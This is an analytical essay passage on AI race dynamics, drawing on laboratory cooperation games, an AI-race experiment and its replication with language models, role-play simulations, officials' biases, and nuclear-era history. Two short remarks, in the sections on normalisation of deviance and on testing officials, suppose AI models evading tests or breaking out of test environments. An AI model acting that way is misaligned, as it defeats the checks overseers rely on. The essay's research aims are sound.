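| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of loss was 10 per cent, the groups were better off not paying. At 90 per cent, a successful group could expect five times as much money as one that did nothing, yet half the groups failed, most of them narrowly. Some of the failures probably came from poor coordination, since the members could not talk to one another.

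These percentages don't apply to AI, because they depend on how much each player must give up for safety. A fair share was half of each student's money, so paying made sense only if the risk was above 50 per cent. If restraint in AI required a state to give up a hundredth of what a catastrophe would destroy, a risk of just over 1 per cent would justify it. The finding that a common danger can be large enough to justify cooperation and still fail to produce it does apply to AI.

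The students also had less reason to compete than states do, because a student who paid less than the others finished with more money but could not use it to dominate them. Some of Milinski's later work comes closer to international bargaining. In Milinski (2015), *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, groups of 18 played three such games in a row, divided into six "countries" of three. Extortionate strategies did best. An extortionate player gives less than a fair share and relies on the others to cover the shortfall to avoid losing everything. A shared danger can therefore give a bargaining advantage to whoever seems least worried by it.

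### Not knowing how bad, and not knowing how close

Milinski's students knew exactly how much money would make them safe, but governments rarely have such precise knowledge about a real danger. Scott Barrett's *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (2012) examines the effect of this uncertainty. If countries know the threshold that triggers a catastrophe, and avoiding it is worth much more than it costs, a treaty can easily keep them on the safe side. In that case, Barrett wrote, "nature herself enforces an agreement". Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do doesn't change this result, but uncertainty about the threshold usually makes cooperation collapse.

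In a hypothetical game, ten players have £50 each, and each will lose £30 unless the group pays £100 into a fund. If everyone else pays £10, a player who pays less than £10 saves at most £10 and loses £30. But a player who expects the others to pay nothing should pay nothing too, so the game is a trust dilemma.

Suppose the players know only that the loss will be between £20 and £40. The average loss is still £30, and withholding a pound is still a very bad bargain.

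Now suppose the loss is £30 again, but the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between £50 and £150. Within that range, each extra pound lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth only 30p to the player who pays the pound, so the player keeps it. But it is worth £3 to the ten players together, and each would be better off if they all paid £15 to rule out the disaster than if they all paid nothing and lost £30. Uncertainty about the threshold turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

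Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) found the same pattern in the laboratory. When players knew the threshold, fear of crossing it made collective action "virtually assured", even if they were unsure how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was. In this and similar experiments, groups that knew the threshold mostly paid what they had pledged, while groups unsure of it pledged less than they had proposed and paid even less.

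In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), the pair varied how uncertain the threshold was. They predicted that cooperation would succeed below a certain level of uncertainty and fail above it, and their results strongly supported this. In the invented example, that level is a range £30 wide. If the players know that the threshold is between £95 and £105, each pound lowers the risk by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth £3 to the player who pays the pound, so each player gains by paying.

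Under Grieco's formula, players' concern for relative gains matters less the clearer the threshold is. A player who withholds a pound always ends up £1 ahead of each of the others, because they all suffer the same disaster. With a known threshold, the player values withholding at −29 + k, so even a state intensely concerned with its rank should pay. With an uncertain threshold, the extra k can be enough to make the player withhold. If k is 1, a player will pay only if the range is no more than £15 wide, half the width that a player indifferent to the others would tolerate.

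Loss of control over AI looks more like the uncertain threshold. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before people can no longer control it, or how much safety work would be enough. A government considering a slightly more powerful system can therefore reasonably think that this step probably won't cause the catastrophe, and it would get most of the benefit of taking it. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about climate thresholds can never fall to nearly zero, and the same may be true for AI. But the 2014 experiment suggests that researchers wouldn't need to find the exact point of danger, and that narrowing the range far enough could bring cooperation back quite suddenly.

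The threshold games are an imperfect comparison for AI safety because all players pay into the same fund, so a generous player can make up for a stingy one. AI safety is more like Hirshleifer's sea wall, which fails at its lowest stretch, so cooperation is harder for states than it was for Barrett and Dannenberg's players.

### An AI race between strangers

An experiment published in July 2026 put people in something closer to an AI race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers online, of whom 340 completed the study. They paired the volunteers and told them that each was running a company in a race for technological supremacy. The race worked as follows:

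1. In each round, both players choose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moves a company forward by one step and unsafe development by one and a half.
2. If both choose safe, each earns 1 point. If both choose unsafe, each earns 2. If they differ, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
3. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
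4. The company that is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. If the two are level, they split the prize.
5. The winner, or each player in a tie, may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which that player chose unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Two players who always choose safe tie, and in a race of average length each earns 59 points, 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds. Two players who always choose unsafe also tie, and each earns 68 points (50 + 18), but they keep the points only if they avoid a setback. If the maximum risk is r, each can expect 68 × (1 − r) points, which equals 59 when r is about 13 per cent. Above that, both players do worse if they always choose unsafe than if they always choose safe.

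The table gives the expected earnings of players who make the same choice in every round, and the share of unsafe choices in the experiment from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56% |

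At a maximum risk of 10 per cent there is no dilemma, because both players do better by being unsafe. At 60 and 90 per cent, the payoffs in the table form a trust dilemma. More than half of the choices at these risks were unsafe, although two players who always played safe could each expect at least twice as much as two who never did.

Part of the reason may be that players can mix safe and unsafe choices. If the maximum risk is 60 per cent and one player always chooses safe, a rival who chooses unsafe in one of nine rounds finishes half a step ahead, with a setback risk of only about 7 per cent. The rival can expect roughly 103 points instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that, for this reason, always choosing safe is not a stable strategy at any of the three risks. Because a tiny lead wins the whole prize, the experiment is the highly decisive kind of race that theorists consider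 most dangerous.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at a 90 per cent risk than at 60 per cent, but found almost no difference. Players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour either. Unsafe play was more common at 10 per cent, but the researchers added that condition later and recruited its participants separately. About 69 per cent of those participants were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent condition, so the difference in play may not be due entirely to the level of risk.

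A rival's previous move mattered more. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the idea that racing spreads because each side expects it from the other. The researchers caution that both players' choices depend on everything that happened earlier in the race, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of a single move.

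The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, a player one step behind had odds of choosing unsafe about a third higher than a player who was level. The difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). By contrast, among players who had just chosen unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

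The greatest difficulty in applying the result to loss of control is that a setback took only the winner's money. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the best strategy was to start safe, then copy the rival. Against an unsafe rival, a player who did this stayed half a step behind and lost the race, but couldn't suffer a setback. A state can't protect itself by falling behind if its rival's runaway AI would ruin both states.

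The experiment shows that competition can keep people risking their own winnings, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a risk that both sides shared. A shared risk might have led them to hold back to protect each other, or to see less point in being careful when a rival could ruin them anyway. Milinski's groups are better evidence on this question.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues replicated the experiment with copies of seven language models playing the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 to 83 per cent across the models, compared with 56 per cent for the human players.

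One model, GPT-5.4-nano, came close to the human average at 54 per cent, but similar averages can come from very different behaviour. The researchers identified 11 patterns in the players' sequences of moves. The human players showed all 11, while some models repeated only two or three.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether an eighth, smaller model understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected winnings only 17 per cent. It never chose the unsafe option when the researchers described a technology race, but did so in up to a third of its moves when they described a different scenario with the same payoffs.

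Wording had an even stronger effect on the larger models. For some of these models, the researchers varied the description of the executive being played, from very cautious to risk-loving. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, the gap between those who had picked the safest gamble and those who had picked the riskiest was only about five points.

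The models are poor stand-ins for governments because a researcher could show that states would race, or that they wouldn't, by changing the model or a sentence in its instructions. The models also have no voters, army or history with a rival. At most, the replication is a reason not to treat simulated leaders as evidence about real ones.

### Acting out the race

Simulations with human players are less controlled than laboratory games but present a richer situation. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about the development of advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes what the exercise's three main facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

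In a typical game, 8 to 12 people form four teams. Two play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its researchers and computing power among AI projects and can take two other actions, such as passing a law, stealing a rival's research or blockading Taiwan. Teams can keep their plans secret, and the facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The game ends around when someone builds AI powerful enough to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Another roll then usually decides whether that AI is safe.

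No team in any game delayed releasing this final system because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Many players already worried about AI risks. Teams playing companies spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was, but some neglected it themselves as the end of the game approached.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams sometimes agreed to pause before anyone had built the most advanced AI, and that these games often went better. But agreements to slow down or to develop the final system jointly were rare. After such an agreement, the facilitator told the teams how hard it would be to cheat under the inspections they had set up, then secretly asked each team whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with a lot of AI capacity chose to cheat. This resembles Abraham and colleagues' repeated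 model, in which restraint lasts while the prize is distant and breaks down as it gets close.

In quite a few games, the team in second place also launched a cyberattack or military strike to stop the leader from finishing. Sometimes it attacked even though the leader had worked hard on safety, because it feared living permanently under the leader's power and values. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often depends on a prior agreement that neither side will use advanced AI to end the other's independence. If so, reducing the fear of domination may be at least as important as increasing the fear of an accident.

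It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the players and how much from the game. The facilitators helped design the exercise, judged the results of the players' actions and then wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence is their memory of what usually happened.

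The rules could also explain some of the behaviour. Each team had its own conditions for winning, and a team that postponed its final system near the last turn would have no later turn in which to benefit from its caution. A real government could still benefit after a six-month delay. Players may also have wanted to see how the story ended, and they risked nothing worse than an unlucky dice roll.

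### Students, role-players and officials

Milinski's students could lose at most €40, and the AI-race players could lose a few pounds. Officials deciding whether to build a dangerous AI would fear an accident far more, which could make them more careful, but they would also fear defeat far more. No laboratory can reproduce either fear, so we can't use the 56 per cent of unsafe choices in the AI-race experiment to predict how often governments would race.

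Comparing two versions of a game is more useful, provided that the researchers change only one thing. Barrett and Dannenberg's result deserves the most weight because it follows from the players' incentives, and any government that compared costs and benefits would face the same incentives if it did not know where the danger began. The students' trouble with coordination is less worrying because governments can send diplomats, sign treaties and inspect each other's laboratories, whereas Milinski's players could only choose whether to pay. Even so, half of his groups succeeded at the highest risk.

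Governments also differ from individuals in ways that make cooperation harder. Unlike anonymous players in an online experiment, they face militaries that ask for new weapons, companies that lobby against a pause, and existing disputes with their rivals, such as the one over Taiwan. Decisions about AI will come out of arguments among officials, generals and executives, some of whom would gain from a race even if their country did not.

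Role-playing is better at revealing possibilities than at measuring how likely they are. A strategist might not think of the runner-up attacking a safely run project until several teams had done it. But how often such attacks happen in games reveals little about the real danger, especially when the players are imagining a government they don't know. Almost all the in-person Intelligence Rising games took place in Britain, the United States or elsewhere in Europe, and the facilitators noticed that many players felt more comfortable playing Western teams. Teams playing China usually behaved more consistently than teams playing the United States and took safety at least as seriously, but this is evidence of what mostly Western players believe about Beijing. Games in which American and Chinese officials played their own governments would be more informative, although officials who knew that the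 other side was watching might play to make an impression.

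## Why officials weigh a rival above their own technology's accidents

An official deciding whether to slow an AI project must weigh the danger that a rival will pull ahead against the danger that their own country's system will escape control. The case for cooperation requires officials to give more weight to losing control. Research on judgement, organisations and politics suggests that they may give it less, even when the two dangers are equally likely and harmful. But most of the experiments in this research tested students or members of the public. Officials who play down a disputed danger may also have good reasons to doubt it.

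### Harm that somebody intended

People tend to think a harm is larger if somebody meant it. *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (Ames and Fiske, 2013) tested this with stories that changed the cause of a harm but not the harm itself. In one study, 80 people read about a chief executive whose poor investment cut his employees' pay. Those who thought he had done it on purpose rated the harm 39 per cent higher than those who thought he had made a mistake (*A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, Scientific American).

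Another 55 people read about a town that had lost its water and saw the resulting costs in quick succession. The costs totaled $2,862. People who thought nobody had intended the shortage estimated the total at $2,753, while those who thought a man had caused it deliberately estimated $5,120. People made the same kind of error even when they could earn money by being accurate. Ames and Fiske think people want to blame the culprit and exaggerate the harm as they build a case against him.

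In Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, the two psychologists suggest that this may be one reason why policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism compared with malnutrition, though they did not test policymakers. The closest evidence comes from *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, which compared judges and attorneys with people who had no legal training. All three groups rated intentional harms as more severe than comparable accidental ones. The judges and attorneys agreed with the others about intentional harms but rated accidental harms as less severe, so legal experience seems to have widened the gap.

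A bias of this size could change a government's decision, but only when the choice is close. In the worked example from the formal models, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 25 per cent if one state races and 50 per cent if both do. A state with k at 1 then holds back even when its rival races, because it values staying out at −47.5 and joining in at −50. If its officials exaggerate the harm of defeat by 39 per cent, from −30 to −41.7, they will value staying out at −56.3 and race if their rival does. They would still prefer joint restraint, so the bias creates a trust dilemma where restraint had been the best choice whatever the rival did.

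The same bias could also discourage racing. If people come to see a misaligned AI system as an enemy in its own right, they may exaggerate the harm it could cause, as they do with a human culprit.

### Disasters outside anyone's experience

People also judge rare events differently depending on how they learn about them. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel six choices between two gambles. Half the students read the odds. The others learned about the odds by clicking a button for each gamble, which drew one of its results. They could click as often as they liked before choosing.

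One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly smaller on average, and 64 per cent of the students who had read the odds chose it, compared with 28 per cent of those who had clicked to draw results. Across the six choices, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. The students who clicked typically drew only about 15 results per choice, and 78 per cent saw the rare event less often than its true odds predicted.

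Some researchers think these small samples explain the whole effect, since a student who never draws the bad result has no reason to expect it. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) tests whether people underweight rare events for other reasons too. The dispute matters less for AI because nobody has experienced a catastrophic loss of control, so either explanation would lead people who rely on experience to underrate the risk.

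But officials can also learn about risks from briefings. Hertwig and colleagues compare a parent who reads that a vaccine causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000 with a doctor who has vaccinated many children and never seen one. The parent may worry too much and the doctor too little. An official who uses AI every day without trouble is like the doctor, while one who reads a 10 per cent estimate in a briefing is like the parent. This research predicts complacency only among officials who trust their experience more than the briefing.

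### Feeling in control

The illusion of control is the tendency to overestimate how much one's own actions affect an outcome. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) describes an experiment in which people pressed a button to try to make a particular colour appear on a screen. A computer determined the colour, but the participants thought they had substantial control over it. Other studies found that people bet more readily on a die when they roll it themselves, and that stress makes them prefer strategies that make them feel in control, even when those strategies work less well.

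Officials may underestimate a danger from their own state's laboratory because they have authority over it. They can replace its director, order more tests or cut its funding, but can do none of these things to a rival's laboratory. Much of this control is real, but officials overestimate it if they assume that authority over the engineers guarantees control over the system they build.

None of these experiments tested the illusion of control on officials, but there is good evidence that officials are overconfident in general. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 1,900 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that statements the officials thought 90 per cent likely to be true were true only about 60 per cent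 of the time. Two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements.

Overconfidence alone does not explain why officials weigh a rival above an accident, because an overconfident official may be too sure that a laboratory is safe or too sure that it is about to cause a disaster. Friedman also found that officials were especially prone to false positives, meaning that they gave too much credence to statements that turned out to be false. This tendency could lead them to put too much faith in false claims about either a rival's progress or a runaway AI.

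### The hawk's advantage

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon imagine a leader listening to a hawk and a dove. They argue that common biases will make the hawk more persuasive than the evidence warrants. One of the seven biases they list is positive illusions, which include the illusion of control and make each side overrate its chances. The table describes the others, with one experiment on each and the bias's possible effect on competition over AI.

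| Bias | Experiment | Possible effect on competition over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental attribution error: explaining what others do by their character rather than their situation | Readers thought essay writers held the views they expressed about Fidel Castro, even when told that the writers had no choice | Officials take a rival's rapid progress as a bid for dominance, when it may be a response to their own |
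| Illusion of transparency: overestimating how well others can read one's intentions | Negotiators overestimated how well the other side understood what they wanted | A government with peaceful aims does too little to reassure its rival |
| Loss aversion: feeling a loss more strongly than an equal gain | People who owned a mug valued it at $7.12, and people who did not valued it at $3.50 | Each side feels its own concessions more than its rival's |
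| Risk seeking in losses: gambling to avoid a certain loss | Most people preferred a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $900 | A state that is behind gambles on an unsafe system |
| Pseudo-certainty: ignoring the chance that a situation may never arise | 74 per cent chose a prize that was certain if they reached a second stage, but only 42 per cent chose it when they saw the combined odds | Officials prepare for a showdown and forget that it may not happen |
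| Reactive devaluation: distrusting an offer because a rival made it | Israeli Jews rated an Israeli peace plan lower when they thought it was Palestinian | One government rejects a useful safety proposal because the other suggested it |

Pseudo-certainty applies most clearly to safe racing. Suppose that a lead would cut a country's chance of losing a confrontation from 40 to 20 per cent, but racing for it would raise the chance that a confrontation occurs from 20 to 50 per cent. The overall chance of losing a confrontation is then 8 per cent without the race (0.2 × 0.4) and 10 per cent with it (0.5 × 0.2). An official who thinks only about what happens in a confrontation will still choose to race.

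Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that nobody can prove that a bias caused a particular decision, and that they noticed the hawkish pattern by chance and have no deep explanation for it. Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (2007) reports that the journalist Matthew Continetti objected to an earlier version of their argument, saying that doves show the same biases just as often. For example, a dove may mistake a rival's temporary good behaviour for a friendly character.

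The list also has a gap when applied to AI, because most of its biases concern how people see an opponent. A runaway AI would be a loss too, so loss aversion could make officials more careful. Kahneman and Renshon note that people give too much weight to small probabilities, which could make an accident seem more likely than it is once someone describes it.

### Who took part in the experiments

Most of these findings come from people who have never held public office.

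| Finding | People tested | Were they officials? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended harms seem larger | Volunteers, judges and attorneys | Judges only, and none who dealt with national security |
| People who rely on experience underweight rare events | 100 students | No |
| People overestimate their control | Laboratory volunteers | No |
| People are too sure of their judgements | About 1,900 national security officials | Yes |
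| Biases favour hawks | Mostly laboratory volunteers, with some interviews of political activists in the Middle East | Mostly not |

Officials may well behave like everyone else. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz) re-examines Kertzer's comparison of experiments run on both ordinary citizens and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Kertzer originally found that effects differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons. But officials are hard to recruit, and when few take part, a real difference between them and the public may not be statistically significant.

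Deciding in groups may not reduce these biases much either. In other experiments on foreign-policy choices, groups were as prone to them as individuals, whether one person made the final decision or the members decided together.

### Organisations that get used to danger

Even an unbiased official depends on what an organisation reports. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used the American military's handling of nuclear weapons to compare two theories of accidents. According to one, well-run organisations can operate dangerous technology almost without failure. According to the other, which Sagan found more convincing, accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody fully understands.

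His examples include two false alarms during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded and sent pilots to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them taking off. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida, because someone had run a test tape simulating an attack just as a satellite came into view.

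Sagan argued that the military learned less from such incidents than it should have. Reporting a mistake could damage an officer's career, secrecy stopped units from learning about one another's errors, and investigations tended to blame individuals instead of the system. Commanders could also see a near-accident as proof that the safeguards worked. For these reasons, a leader might receive alarming reports about the enemy and reassuring ones about the leader's own forces.

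The record also supports a more hopeful view, since none of these incidents led to an accidental nuclear war and the military could change its practices when an accident was too public to ignore. The United States ended its routine flights of nuclear-armed bombers after one crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 and scattered radioactive material over the ice.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how careful people can come to accept a danger. She called the process the normalisation of deviance:

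1. In 1981, engineers found that hot gas had damaged a rubber seal in one of the space shuttle's booster rockets, which the design did not allow for.
2. They studied the damage, decided that the seal had enough margin to be safe, and kept flying.
3. More damage appeared on later flights, but the shuttles returned safely, so the engineers and managers came to treat it as normal.
4. In January 1986, a seal failed after an unusually cold night, and the *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

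Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, found that managers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers estimated it at closer to 1 in 100. The safe flights before *Challenger* could not show which estimate was right. Even if the engineers were right, there was a 79 per cent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss.

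AI developers also learn about their systems by using them. If a model evades a test and no serious harm follows, the laboratory may decide that such behaviour is normal. It may be right, but a run of harmless incidents is weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do.

### Who gets the blame

Political incentives can also lead officials to weigh a rival above accidents. Officials can see a rival's new weapon, and their domestic opponents can ask why the country does not have one. In 1960, John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, though the United States was ahead. Candidates cannot prove that a cautious official prevented an accident.

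In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with government spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for spending on preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Voters who don't reward preparation for familiar disasters such as floods may be even less likely to reward preparation for a kind of AI accident that nobody has seen.

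This incentive is weaker after a smaller accident, because a government that ignored the warning will get the blame if another accident happens. It also depends on who can tell that a country has fallen behind. Voters can hardly judge whether a rival's model is three months ahead, but AI companies can, and they will have an interest in telling officials and the public.

### Whether the first atomic bomb could ignite the air

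The atomic bomb is the best-known case of a weapon's builders investigating whether it could destroy everyone. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, soon concluded that the gas would lose energy too quickly to sustain the reaction. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave the detailed argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report of August 1946, a year after the first test. They deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen would react and still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. At the narrowest margin, losses were about 1.6 times gains, and this occurred at temperatures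 far beyond what the bombs of the time could produce. But they recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

The question arose when the physicists still feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Arthur Compton, who had discussed it with Robert Oppenheimer in 1942, wrote in his 1956 memoir that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. In his view, avoiding a shared catastrophe should matter more than avoiding defeat by a rival, but he wrote this long after the war and never had to make the choice.

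His limit of three in a million is also doubtful evidence, because Bethe later denied that anyone had calculated such a probability and said the reaction was impossible.

The episode does show that competition need not stop people from checking. The physicist Robert Serber recalled that the question reached Washington in a document and that officials kept asking about it. But a few physicists could do the check on paper, from laws they trusted, without delaying the bomb. Nobody can yet calculate whether a highly capable AI system will escape control, and tests that would reduce the uncertainty may use up months of a developer's lead.

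Even physicists who were among the best in their field could underestimate their own weapons. In 1954, the American Castle Bravo test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because the designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly contribute to the explosion.

### Nuclear winter in Washington and Moscow

In the 1980s, some scientists argued that a large nuclear attack could ruin the attacker even without retaliation. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a study in *Science* on the effects of smoke from burning cities. They estimated that a 5,000-megaton war could darken the sky and lower inland temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. Even a 100-megaton attack might have severe effects if it set enough cities on fire. A state that struck first could therefore destroy its own harvests, which made nuclear winter a self-generated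 risk.

Congress required the Defense Department to report on nuclear winter. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, sent a short report in March 1985, in which he accepted that nuclear winter was possible but stressed the uncertainty. He concluded that the findings strengthened the case for deterrence and for Reagan's missile defence programme, both of which the government had supported before the research appeared. Reagan took the danger more seriously in public, and said that year that scientists thought a nuclear war might leave no victor because it would wipe out life as people knew it.

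In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran their own climate simulation and also predicted severe cooling. The Soviet government publicised the danger abroad, which helped its campaign against American weapons, but its own stockpile kept growing until about 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models had been a great stimulus to act against the arms race. But he said this many years later, and he also had economic and political reasons to cut weapons.

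The doubters had reason to question the 1983 nuclear winter calculation, which treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans' warmth. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a fuller model, found much milder cooling, and concluded that the most apocalyptic forecasts were very unlikely. But in 2007, Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov used a modern climate model and again found that a large nuclear war could have catastrophic effects on the climate.

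Uncertainty alone does not explain why the American military neglected fire damage. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden showed that American planners had spent decades calculating the damage from a nuclear bomb's blast while leaving out the damage from the fires it would start. She argued that they had built their expertise and routines around blast, and that the physics did not justify the omission. Smoke from those fires would cause a nuclear winter, so the military had neglected the source of the danger long before anyone asked it to judge the consequences.

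### Biased or reasonably doubtful

An unbiased official may still decide to race. Suppose that forecasters put the risk of a catastrophe at 10 per cent, but the official thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that they are right, and that the risk is 0.1 per cent if they are wrong. The official's combined estimate is (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 2.08 per cent. In the worked example from the formal models, a state with k at 1 would race alone if the risk was below about 3 per cent, even if each side would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. The official therefore races, but would hold back if they gave the forecasters a 30 per cent chance of being right, because the estimate would then be 3.07 per cent.

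Reasonable doubt partly explains why officials discounted the dangers of their own technology. Physicists could show that the atmosphere would not ignite, and early estimates of nuclear winter did change a good deal. But officials often act on weak evidence about enemies, such as the estimates behind the missile gap. After the attacks of September 2001, according to Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said that the government should respond to a 1 per cent chance of terrorists obtaining a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. Friedman's officials were also too ready to believe false statements, which does not suggest that they were sceptical in general.

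It can still be rational for officials to demand stronger evidence for accident risks than for threats from a rival. An enemy may attack because it sees a weak defence, whereas neglecting an accident risk does not encourage the accident in the same way. States have also fought many wars but have never lost control of a superintelligent AI. A government that waits may get better evidence about accidents, although decisive evidence about loss of control might arrive too late to use.

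An experiment on officials could separate bias from reasonable doubt about the estimates. Researchers would describe the same probability of the same loss, with equally good evidence, and vary only whether a rival's attack or an accident at home would cause it. They would also have to tell participants that the rival's decision was already fixed, so that deterrence would not be a reason to spend more. If officials still spent more to prevent the attack, doubt about the estimates could not explain the difference. None of the experiments above did this with national security officials.

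Friedman's method could provide another test. Officials could estimate the chances of specific accidents in their own country's programmes and of specific advances by rivals, and researchers could compare the estimates with what happened. If officials underestimated the accidents and overestimated the advances, that would be good evidence that they give rivals too much weight relative to accidents. Catastrophes are too rare for this test, but smaller failures, such as systems breaking out of a test environment, might happen often enough.

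Governments' conduct would also help show whether officials doubt estimates of accident risk or fear a rival more. An official who honestly doubts an estimate should be willing to pay for research that might confirm it, and to say in advance what result would justify slowing down. If officials refuse both while funding every effort to learn about a rival, doubt is a poor explanation for their choices. The answer would affect what advocates of cooperation should do, since better estimates could persuade officials who doubt the risk but might do little to persuade those who fear an enemy more than an accident.

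## Cold War accident-prevention agreements and the arms race beside them

Between 1963 and 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union signed five agreements meant to stop an accident or misunderstanding from starting a war. They are the clearest historical examples of narrow cooperation, and several proposals for AI borrow from them. The agreements mostly worked, but both countries kept building weapons while observing them.

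### A direct line between leaders

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. At one point, Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) traces the US-Soviet hotline to this experience. A 1958 proposal for a direct line had failed. The United States proposed one again two months after the crisis, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the line opened that August.

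The 1963 hotline linked teletype machines in Washington and Moscow through cable and radio circuits, which Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes. The governments reserved it for emergencies, and operators kept it working with test messages. One of these, according to the American broadcaster VOA, was a Russian description of a sunset.

The first substantive hotline message came from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on 5 June 1967, the day war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours (Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*). The superpowers backed opposite sides and exchanged 20 messages during the war. President Johnson used his to assure Moscow that he also wanted a ceasefire. But on 10 June Kosygin threatened military action unless Israel stopped within hours, and warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson answered by moving American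 warships towards Syria. The danger passed partly because Israel had by then taken the territory it wanted.

Leaders continued to use the hotline to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he sent a message in 1971, during the India-Pakistan war, "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he used it to send his toughest message as president, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Barack Obama used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against interfering in the American election, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

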